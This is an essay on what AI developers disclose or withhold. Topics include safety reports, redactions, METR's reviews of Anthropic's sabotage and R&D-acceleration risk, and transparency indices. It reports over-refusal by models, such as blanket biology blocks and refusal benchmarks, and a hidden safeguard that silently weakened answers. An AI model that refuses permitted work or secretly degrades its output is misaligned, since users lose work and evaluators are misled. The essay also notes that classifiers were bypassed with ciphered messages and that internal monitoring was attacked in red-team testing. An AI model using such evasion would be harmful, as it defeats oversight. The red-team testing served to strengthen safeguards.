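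Coordinated disclosure resolves most of this conflict when a fix exists. It works less well here because a developer can block one extraction method while the personal data stays in the model's weights, where another method could reach it. This is more like the case of the master keys, where the only complete remedy was to change the locks. Researchers can reduce the harm by immediately publishing how often a model leaks personal data and which kinds, while withholding the method until the developer has had time to respond. They should not withhold it indefinitely, because the developer could then use its own failure to fix the fault as a reason to keep the method secret.

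A researcher who finds a flaw in a model doesn't always know whom to warn. Bommasani and colleagues note that a method of getting past one model's safeguards often works on many others, and that a flaw in one model can affect the companies that build products on it. They say the infrastructure for passing warnings to all these parties is "sorely needed". A researcher who tells only the company whose model she tested may leave many others exposed when she publishes.

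### The details of safeguards

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, examine what companies could reveal about the models they use for their own research. They distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch particular violations. Describing how a company trains a model to be honest will generally not expose a weakness. Describing exactly how a classifier works might. (A classifier, in this context, is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the ones it judges dangerous.)

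Bommasani and colleagues write that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI. Computer security specialists use the phrase for systems that are safe only as long as nobody knows how they work. This claim is compatible with keeping some details secret if obscurity can delay an attacker but cannot replace a sound safeguard. A classifier will always make some mistakes, and someone who knows its exact rules will find them faster. But if nobody outside the company looks for those mistakes, they will remain until an attacker finds them.

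The record so far supports giving skilled outsiders access. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI let British and American government testers examine unpublished versions of their classifiers. The testers found several ways round the classifiers, including writing messages in cipher, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. David Rein of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses.

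Companies may also want secrecy for a less respectable reason, which is that test results could show their safeguards are poor. Charnock and colleagues, who discuss this reason separately, suggest that confidential reviews would make companies more willing to be examined. They also warn that pressure to publish could discourage a company from looking too closely at its own practices. That is a real drawback of disclosure rules. But embarrassing results are not an information hazard in the sense that matters here, and when a company leaves results out, outsiders cannot tell whether they were hazardous or only embarrassing.

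### When the safeguards cause harm

Safeguards meant to prevent harm can also cause it by wrongly refusing people's requests, monitoring them or shutting them out. The people affected need some of the information that companies withhold to keep the safeguards effective.

Fable 5 is a well-documented example of wrongful refusal. Anthropic says it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, and had an older model answer them instead, because misuse could be catastrophic and better classifiers would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Fortune (2026) reported that at the launch the company said at least 95 per cent of sessions used only Fable's own answers, and acknowledged that it might block some harmless requests at first.

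Two months later Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported that, in its own tests, biology-related switches to a less capable model fell by about 85 per cent. It still intended to block dangerous and ambiguous research, such as virology and toxicology. So most of what the first version had stopped was material that Anthropic was willing to allow in August, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results. The people affected still got answers, but from a weaker model. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quoted the founder of a company that directs customers' requests to different models. He said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

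A fall of 85 per cent does not show how many people Anthropic had wrongly refused, or whether some groups fared worse than others. A patient asking about a tropical disease may use more words that trigger a classifier than one asking about a sprained ankle. Publishing error rates for ordinary medical questions, by disease and language, would let outsiders check this and would give an attacker almost no help.

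Outsiders have measured refusals themselves. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 141 requests for help with protein design, in sets of three. Each set applied the same task to a human protein with no known danger, a protein from a more dangerous germ, and a toxin or pathogen under strict controls. They put each request to 19 models five times. Each model refused between 0.1 and 94.6 per cent of the requests.

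Models that refused more requests were not necessarily better at telling high-risk requests from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this ability with a statistic called Youden's J, which here amounts to the share of high-risk requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refused 95 per cent of both would score 0, and one that refused 90 per cent of the high-risk requests and 10 per cent of the harmless ones would score 0.8. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh for refusals overall. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than its predecessors and was no better at refusing high-risk requests.

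All the requests were meant to resemble legitimate research, so even a refusal in the high-risk group may have been a mistake. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. Weidener and colleagues also work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and wrote partly for people choosing a model to run automated research. Those people lose the whole run if the model refuses one step.

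The researchers needed only black-box access to find the refusals, but could only infer the cause. In 99.8 per cent of Anthropic's refusals the stated reason was safety policy, which suggested that the refusals were a few standard responses rather than fresh decisions. The researchers suspected that the refusals came from the service they used to reach the models, not from the models' weights. Anthropic could confirm or correct this without publishing any of the triggers.

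Two other tests from July 2026 bear on whether wrongful refusals are an unavoidable result of making models safer. *BioTIER* (2026), which tested 52 models on dangerous and harmless biology questions, found that developers could increase refusals in high-risk areas without a matching increase elsewhere, which gives some reason to think they are avoidable. But in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), models refused a significant share of routine research and also missed many concealed threats, because they reacted to the wording of a request more than to the biology behind it.

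That last result is a hard case because scientists can learn from it why a model has refused ordinary work, and attackers can learn that wording matters. The researchers published the general weakness, which is enough for the public to judge the safeguards. The particular disguises that worked are more useful to attackers, and to the developers who have to block them, than to the public.

### Secret safeguards, monitoring and identity checks

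Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that weakened its answers, without telling users, when they seemed to be using it to develop advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic and defended it as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its rules.

A hidden safeguard of this kind can spoil an audit. A researcher who asks the model to help build a test for language models might get a poor answer and conclude that the model lacks the ability or treats her worse than other users. She would have no way to discover the real cause.

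Outsiders learned of the practice only because Anthropic had described it in the system card. After an outcry, the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals altogether. The episode took a few days. To object, people had to know that the safeguard existed and what it did to them, but they didn't need to know exactly which requests triggered it.

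Anthropic stores every customer's Fable 5 data for 30 days for safety monitoring, even if an earlier contract promised that it would keep nothing, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. The company says it needs the data to improve its classifiers and will not train models on it. *Behold Mythos!* describes the purpose as managing malicious activity. A law firm or clinic that chose the service because it stored nothing must now accept the storage or use another model.

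Such a customer would want to know how many conversations the company's staff read, who else can see them, how often the police receive them and how many people lose their accounts by mistake. Publishing those numbers would not help anyone plan an attack. But the company can reasonably keep secret the patterns that make it look at a conversation.

Identity checks create a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues describe vetting users as a common way to restrict risky models to trusted people. Applicants must hand over personal information, and vetting may shut out students, independent scientists and researchers in poorer countries, who have no well-known institution to vouch for them. A company could largely show whether this happens by publishing how many applications it accepts and rejects, by country and type of employer. It would not need to reveal how it detects forged documents, which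 would help forgers.

### Harmless facts in combination

One objection to classifying each piece of information separately as dangerous or harmless is that facts that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. US courts call a version of this the mosaic theory, which the government uses to argue that an enemy could piece together secrets from minor pieces of information.

Facts about AI that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. The name of a labelling contractor, its office address and the fact that one team there rates answers about weapons are each unremarkable, but a spy who has all three could work out whom to bribe. Usage statistics carry a similar risk on a smaller scale. If a table breaks down medical questions by town, age and week, and one of its cells contains only one person, readers may be able to identify that person. Capable models also make such facts easier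 to find and combine.

Bengio and colleagues raise a related worry that small increases in marginal risk from open-weight models can add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that each new release raises the chance of a successful attack by 1 in 10,000 over the previous one. Each developer can truthfully say that its release added very little, but after twenty releases the chance has risen by 20 in 10,000.

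These are good reasons to review the whole set of disclosures, not just the latest one. But almost any fact could be part of some dangerous combination, so that possibility alone doesn't justify withholding everything. A developer that raises this objection should be able to tell a reviewer which facts combine, what an attacker could do with the result, and which of the facts are already public. It can then usually leave out the fact that connects the others. In the labellers example, the company can publish wages, hours and the contractor's name but leave out which team handles weapons.

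Secrecy also stops outsiders from combining harmless facts into evidence of harm. The selection rate for one job at one employer proves little. It took the records of 156 employers to show that the same vendor's models were repeatedly rejecting the same people, and any of those employers could have said its own figures were too minor to matter.

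## Closed publication in model reports and research papers

Leading developers once routinely published much of this information. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and listed the datasets it was trained on, with each one's share of the training data. Three years later, the company published almost none of this about GPT-4, and other developers have since cut back too. The companies have given various reasons for publishing less, and sometimes they have given no reason.

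### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the usual design for a language model, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. OpenAI left out the model's size and other details of its architecture, the hardware, the computing power used for training, how it built the dataset, and the training method. It cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons.

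The omissions affect even the research OpenAI chose to present. The company had predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. It published graphs of these predictions, but set GPT-4's computing power at 1 and gave the other models' computing power as fractions of that. Readers can see that the predictions were good, but can't tell how much computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

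OpenAI did not say which reason applied to which omission, though a training method would be far more useful to an attacker than the model's size. The company promised to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

In a 2023 interview with The Verge, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave competition as the main reason for the company's secrecy. He said that GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a very long time to build and that many other companies wanted to do the same. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models grew more powerful. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work openly in its early years.

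Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* collected researchers' objections. Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic said that without the training data nobody could tell which biases were built into the model or decide where people should not use it. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said she could not rely on results she could not verify or repeat. She also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how many hours people had spent rating and labelling text. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, asked how outside researchers could suggest fixes when the model went wrong.

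Schmidt overstated his objection. OpenAI's report included a system card that discussed bias and privacy, and outsiders with black-box access could still measure many biases, though they could not trace them to their source. Luccioni's point about labour is harder to answer, because two months earlier *Time* had needed internal documents to report on the labellers in Kenya.

### Hidden reasoning

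In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Users see only a summary, which the model also writes. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), attributed the decision to hide the full chain to user experience, competitive advantage, and the company's wish to monitor the reasoning.

The third reason concerns safety, but not keeping information from attackers. OpenAI hoped to read the model's reasoning for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user. It thought this would work only if the model could write freely, so it did not want to train the model to keep its reasoning polite or within the rules. It also did not want to show customers reasoning without that training.

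This is a sensible argument for keeping raw reasoning out of a consumer product, but it does not explain withholding the reasoning from an outside auditor, who would read it for much the same purpose as OpenAI. Competitive advantage explains that better, because a rival could train its own model on the reasoning. Soon after the launch, users who had tried to make o1 reveal its reasoning said OpenAI had emailed them, threatening to withdraw their access.

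An auditor of a hiring product could use the text of the model's reasoning. If it includes a remark that an applicant is probably over fifty, she knows at least that the model inferred the applicant's likely age. She learns much less from reasoning that doesn't mention age, because such explanations are unreliable. A summary is even weaker evidence because it may leave out the sentence she is looking for.

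Other developers at first showed more. The Chinese company DeepSeek let users read the full reasoning of its R1 model in January 2025, and also published the weights. Google and Anthropic showed raw reasoning for some models early that year, but by mid-year both showed most users only summaries. Anthropic still offered some customers full access on request. One of the 100 items Wan and colleagues score is whether this text is available, and Anthropic's Claude 4 scored the point on that item.

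### Research papers at Google DeepMind

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. It had spoken to seven current and former researchers. Under the new rules, "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to release work that could help competitors or that made Google's Gemini models look worse than others.

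In these accounts, the reason for the changes was competition, not misuse. A person close to the company told the newspaper that the changes helped researchers, who had been frustrated at spending time on work that would never be approved. The person also said that DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year. The company said its policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

Most of the evidence comes from unnamed researchers, so it is hard to say how many papers the rules affected. A six-month delay in publishing a new training method probably does little to hinder people investigating present harms. Reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons could hinder them much more, since they would especially want to read a paper showing that Gemini does worse than its rivals for some group of users.

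### Late and missing reports

In the spring of 2025, three large developers released important models without the usual documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card about three weeks later. ("Model card" is an older name for a system card, and often means a shorter one.) Google said it waited because the first version was experimental. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the delay drew scrutiny from British lawmakers because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

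OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it would not get one because it was "not a frontier model", meaning not among the most advanced. This rule is reasonable if system cards exist only to warn of catastrophic misuse, since an older and more capable model would already have raised the same dangers. It works badly for present harms, because whether a model discriminates has little to do with how advanced it is, and an employer who screens thousands of applicants may well choose a cheaper one.

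Meta released Llama 4 in the same month with a model card but no technical report, and does not appear to have given a reason. Its report on Llama 2 had described the kinds of behaviour Meta tried to prevent, including discrimination and unqualified medical advice. Wan and colleagues found no similar disclosure for Llama 4 in any form. Meta also stopped describing the instructions it gave to people who created training data. Fear of misuse can hardly explain these gaps, because Meta let anyone download Llama 4's weights, which are far more useful to an attacker than a description of those instructions.

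### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

OpenAI employs economists to study how AI affects work. In December 2025 WIRED reported that the company had grown reluctant to publish their unfavourable findings. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays the main allegation, that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about results such as the number of jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this, including Tom Cunningham, who moved to METR. According to WIRED, he told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company.

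WIRED also described an internal message that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote after Cunningham left. Kwon said the company should not avoid hard subjects, but argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world rather than only studying it, people expect it to work on solutions as well as point out problems. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the team did rigorous work on both the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause, and that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist in 2024.

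Neither reply includes a safety reason for withholding anything. Such a reason would be hard to find, since an estimate of how many translators or programmers will lose their jobs would not help anyone make a weapon or attack a power station. Kwon's argument about the company's role might justify publishing a proposed remedy along with a bad forecast, but not keeping the forecast from the workers it concerns.

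The evidence still only partly supports the allegation, because WIRED relied mostly on unnamed people and the public accounts do not identify a finished paper that OpenAI suppressed. There had been earlier signs of strain. Miles Brundage, who had defended the delay of GPT-2, left OpenAI in October 2024. He said one reason was that he wanted more freedom to publish. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was disbanding the team he led and moving its economic researchers elsewhere.

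OpenAI now collaborates with outside economists and graduate students, and brings in some economists part-time to lead their own work. That should make it harder to suppress a result. But the outsiders still depend on the company for records of how people use ChatGPT, so OpenAI can influence which questions they can answer.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published three times so far, is the best attempt to measure whether the whole industry is publishing less, which individual cases can't show. Its researchers give a company one point for each of 100 items it discloses well enough about its most important model. Two researchers score every item separately and then settle their disagreements. In 2025 they agreed 89.4 per cent of the time before discussion.

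Companies can reply before publication. In 2025 they clarified or corrected an average of about 19 answers each, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points. A low score can therefore mean that a company is secretive, or that nobody there spent much time on the index.

The table gives the main results from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) and its two successors. The percentages are the average share of points that companies earned on each subject.

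| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Training data | 20% | 34% | 31% for how companies got it, 15% for its size and contents |
| Data labour | 17% | 50% | no separate score |
| Impact | 11% | 15% | 29% |

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that information companies first published during this process added about 14 points to the average score. This is encouraging because it means companies had been withholding many facts that they were willing to release when asked.

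The fall in 2025 is even harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the earlier items unchanged. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent. The researchers wrote the missing reports for six important companies from public sources, and those companies scored about half as much as the ones that wrote their own.

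Comparing only the six companies that appear in all three editions removes part of this confusion. Their average score was about 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025, so it fell by roughly 11 points from 2024 to 2025, not 17, and remained above its 2023 level. Within this group, OpenAI and Meta scored lower in 2025 than in 2023, while Amazon and the Israeli company AI21 Labs scored much higher.

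The clearest evidence of a retreat is that companies withheld specific facts they had disclosed the year before. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. OpenAI named Microsoft as the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer gave the number. None of these facts would help someone investigate bias or underpaid work, though Meta's missing labelling instructions might.

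The index also counts what companies disclose without auditing whether the disclosures are true. Stanford's AI institute, which houses the project, has partnerships with Google and with IBM, the highest scorer, though Wan and colleagues say the partnerships did not affect the scores.

### Data, labour and impact

Among the scores on present harms, the average for data labour rose from 17 to 50 per cent between 2023 and 2024. The rise overstates how much more the public learned about labellers, because three of the 14 developers earned points by stating that they used no outside labellers. Without them the average was 36 per cent. Only one developer that did use outside labour, Stability AI, said what it paid.

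The 2025 edition groups labour with the other ways of obtaining data. One item covers the instructions a company gives the people who produce its data, and another covers their pay, location and legal protections. These items have no separate average, so the index can't show whether companies became more or less open about labour after 2024.

Bommasani and colleagues found that openness about data access fell from 20 per cent to 7 per cent in 2024. They inferred, as Wan and colleagues later did, that companies fear lawsuits over their data. Only one of the 14 developers disclosed whether its data contained personal information.

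The 2025 impact score is nearly double the 2024 score, but the two measure different things. In 2024 the researchers asked which industries and people a model affected, and whether anyone harmed could seek redress. No developer earned a point for describing the industries or people affected. In 2025 the researchers asked mainly about a model's products, customers and government contracts. They also asked for an assessment of the model's benefits but not its harms, so a company could earn every impact point without mentioning workers or rejected applicants.

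Companies averaged 25 per cent on a new group of items about usage. No company published detailed figures on how much people used its main model, so outsiders can't tell whether a fault in a model affects a hundred people or a hundred million.

### The reasons companies gave

The 2025 edition is also useful as a record of excuses, since several companies explained what they would not disclose. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 items by saying that the information was proprietary and that it wanted to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Amazon said of 33 items that it did not publish the information. Google said this of 30, and gave more specific reasons for some of them:

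- Details of the training data could help someone poison it, which means planting text that changes how a model behaves.
- The amount of computing and the design of the model could reveal trade secrets and help people reverse-engineer it.
- The total cost of building the model was confidential business information.
- The industry had no standard way to report environmental effects.
- Some effects of its models were too complicated to measure.

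Data poisoning is a real safety concern, but Google's answer on computing mixes safety reasons with business ones. Google said that exact numbers could give competitors an idea of its approach, and that "bad actors" could combine them with other facts to work out more. It named the risk as disclosure of trade secrets and, relatedly, of possible security weaknesses, but did not say what an attacker would do with the numbers.

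The reasons for withholding information that Wan and colleagues report do not include the risk of helping someone carry out a biological attack or cause mass harm in some other way. This is not so surprising, because the index does not ask for anything like a pathogen's genetic sequence. Anthropic and Google also cited security when withholding some items, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their models' weights from theft to earn the index's point for that item. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that companies can describe even their security in general terms with little or no downside.

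Company leaders still promise more openness. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wanted to be "extremely transparent". In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) argues that developers could start now by publishing how much computing power went into each model. That would help people follow the pace of AI development, but it would do little for a labeller or a job applicant, who needs other facts.

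### Developers that publish more

Some developers have disclosed nearly everything that others call too sensitive or too difficult to disclose. In 2024 the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow and the open research project BigCode earned all 32 points for disclosing the resources that went into StarCoder, their code-writing model, including the data, labour and computing. They were the only developers to report on the copyright status of their data and the personal information in it.

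IBM did the same for its Granite model in 2025. According to Stanford HAI, it was the only company to describe its training data well enough for outsiders to reproduce it, and the only one to give outside parties such as auditors access to the data. IBM also published Granite's scores for several kinds of risk, including 0.85 for discrimination and 0.81 for leaking personal information, where higher is better. An outsider can learn from these two scores that IBM looked for both problems and roughly what it found, but not how Granite would treat a particular applicant.

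These examples do not show whether the largest developers could be as open about everything. IBM put the total cost of the Granite model at about $10 million, far less than the leading developers spend, and IBM's business customers want to know about legal risks before they buy. A developer with a much more capable model has more to lose if a rival copies its methods.

Developers who release a model's weights don't necessarily disclose everything else, either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable models with downloadable weights and found that none provided the full account of its data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A public consortium in Switzerland has released the weights, data and training code of its national model. It trained the model on public supercomputers, so it didn't face the same commercial pressure to keep its methods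 secret.

Wan and colleagues think the range of scores shows that companies' own choices strongly affect what they publish. On every large group of items about how companies build their models, at least one company scored zero and another scored 90 per cent or more. If outside pressures alone decided this, we would expect the scores to be closer together.

The case for openness is stronger still for information about workers and use, because it depends much less on how capable a model is. Stability AI disclosed what it paid labellers and kept selling its models. Anthropic, which competes directly with OpenAI and Google, has published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude and studies of the economic tasks people use it for. These show which kinds of work people hand to the model, but not whether anyone lost a job as a result. Anthropic chose what to study and publish, but it has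 shown that a leading developer can release this kind of data without exposing individual users' conversations or losing its place in the market.

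## Redacted safety reports and the laws that permit them

A developer may remove passages from a report on a model's risks before publishing it. If it marks the redactions, readers at least know that something is missing, which they might not notice if it silently left a subject out. How well they can judge a redaction depends on whether someone independent has read the removed text and how much that person is free to tell them.

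### How an outside reviewer checks a cut

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covers the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. On 11 February Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full draft of its report, including its proposed cuts. The team asked for more information on over two dozen points, and Anthropic revised the report after reading a draft of the review.

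For each of the five cuts, METR then assessed what kind of material it removed, whether Anthropic's published reason was accurate, whether the cut reasonably balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text was relevant to METR's own disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labelled four of the cuts "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons". METR found these labels roughly right, though one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property.

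In all five cases, METR thought that disclosure would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk. It added that the company could have published part of one passage with little harm. METR's check is useful because readers of the public report could not have made it themselves. It also shows that, by Anthropic's own labels, four of the five cuts in a report on catastrophic risk protected the company's business.

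A non-disclosure agreement also let Anthropic remove sensitive information from METR's review and veto its publication, though METR could tell readers if Anthropic had removed anything. In the end, METR only reworded one minor point, which had revealed too much about how Anthropic had changed its training. METR said it wanted future agreements to drop the general veto.

A reviewer who checks the marked redactions may still miss what the developer never put in the report. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4 per cent of the tasks. METR mentioned this in its review but did not assess whether Anthropic should have included such facts in the report itself.

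Omissions mattered more in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the section on whether AI could take over research and development, notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions. Yet the section relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. Judged only by the number of redactions, the report would have seemed the more open of the two.

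METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it found the published evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen nothing else. It also noticed that Anthropic's summary of the staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". Reporting only that an independent reviewer agreed with the company would have left out these problems.

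METR got better terms for a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which led to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. They could redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the pilot before approving the use of its information, and METR would not announce that it had left.

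METR acknowledges that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected how readily it objected to redactions. It also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement about both the risk and which missing facts mattered.

### The assessment of 5 November 2026

The most disputed redactions so far are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from using AI to do the research. If AI speeds up AI research, AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

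From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and interviews with staff. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the increase. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 times or three times the earlier one.

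Part of the evidence is public. METR used an index that combines a model's results on many tests, and found that Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But when METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most versions fitted the data about equally well. From the public evidence alone, a reader could believe that progress had barely sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled.

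METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic's redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said it had made the cuts to keep back "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It did not claim that the material would help anyone make a weapon or attack a computer system.

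METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some cuts were difficult to describe, because a clear description would have revealed what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

One redaction covered the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning anything that might stop progress from speeding up further, such as a shortage of computing power. Readers know that METR found no clear bottleneck but not how it looked for one, so an economist who expects such a shortage cannot check her forecast against the analysis.

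According to Brinsa, METR itself said that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on catastrophic risk, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all. That is a reasonable view of a voluntary arrangement, since a company that could not protect its methods might have refused to take part.

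### Two versions of the August risk report

METR published a second document the same day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had published the risk report in August and also given METR a private version, so METR could compare the two.

Brinsa quotes both versions. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

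The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate in the private version. However, "not yet by a factor of 2" would also be true of an estimate of 1.1, so readers could not tell how close to 2 Anthropic thought the figure was. They also were not told that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. The reason Anthropic later gave for cutting METR's assessment would hardly justify the difference between the two versions, because knowing that the estimate is uncertain does not help a rival speed up its research.

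METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

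The public knows about the difference only because Anthropic showed METR the private version and let METR describe how it differed. Like LAION and pymetrics, Anthropic drew criticism after letting outsiders look.

### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

On 27 November the House of Commons committee that covers business, innovation, science and trade asked Anthropic for METR's full assessment, in a letter from its chair, Liam Byrne. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he gave the company until 4 December to provide it or explain each redaction.

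Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on the day of the deadline. White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full text or the omitted information. She described the material as "highly commercially sensitive" and said it "could accelerate other AI developers". She gave this reason for all the redactions and did not address them individually. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she added, calling it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

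Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that companies put competition before public safety. He asked for the full text in confidence by 11 December so that his committee could judge the risks to the country.

This request separates two questions that White's letter treated as one. Anthropic's reason for withholding the text is that rivals would learn from it, but they would learn nothing from a document that stayed with the committee. To refuse again on the same ground, the company would have to argue that the committee might leak it. Every additional reader does add some risk, but Anthropic could reduce it by letting members read the text in a closed room without taking copies, as the reviewers of the bird flu papers did in Geneva.

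The committee may have trouble forcing disclosure. Commons committees can formally order people to produce papers, but they have no reliable way to punish a refusal, especially by a company based abroad. The US Congress has stronger powers over an American company, and Mowshowitz suggests that it subpoena Anthropic for the full report and whatever else the company knows.

The dispute concerns only the pace of AI development. METR did not examine whether Claude discriminates against job applicants, reveals personal data or depends on underpaid labellers, so the redactions are not evidence that Anthropic is hiding these harms. The company has published unflattering bias results before, in the system card for Mythos Preview.

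METR had months of cooperation, staff who understood the material and an invitation from the company, but it still could not publish most of its best evidence. A parliamentary committee then asked for that evidence and was refused. Someone investigating present harms, such as a lawyer for rejected job applicants, usually starts with neither an invitation nor a committee's authority. But she may be able to get a court order, and the records she needs would rarely show a rival how to build a better model.

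### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

These disputes come partly from the contracts between evaluators and developers. In September 2026, after Amodei said that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Reuters reported on 13 October that the companies were less generous in private negotiations. They feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take proprietary information to rivals. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone based at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

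Both measures would protect trade secrets but weaken the evaluation somewhat. An employee may speak less freely to an evaluator if a colleague is watching. People who have worked inside several companies are also best placed to notice when one has weaker safeguards than the others. Some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine them.

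Two days later, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Anthropic wants evaluators to see this material and then share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. For the November assessment, the public got the conclusions but not most of the evidence METR valued.

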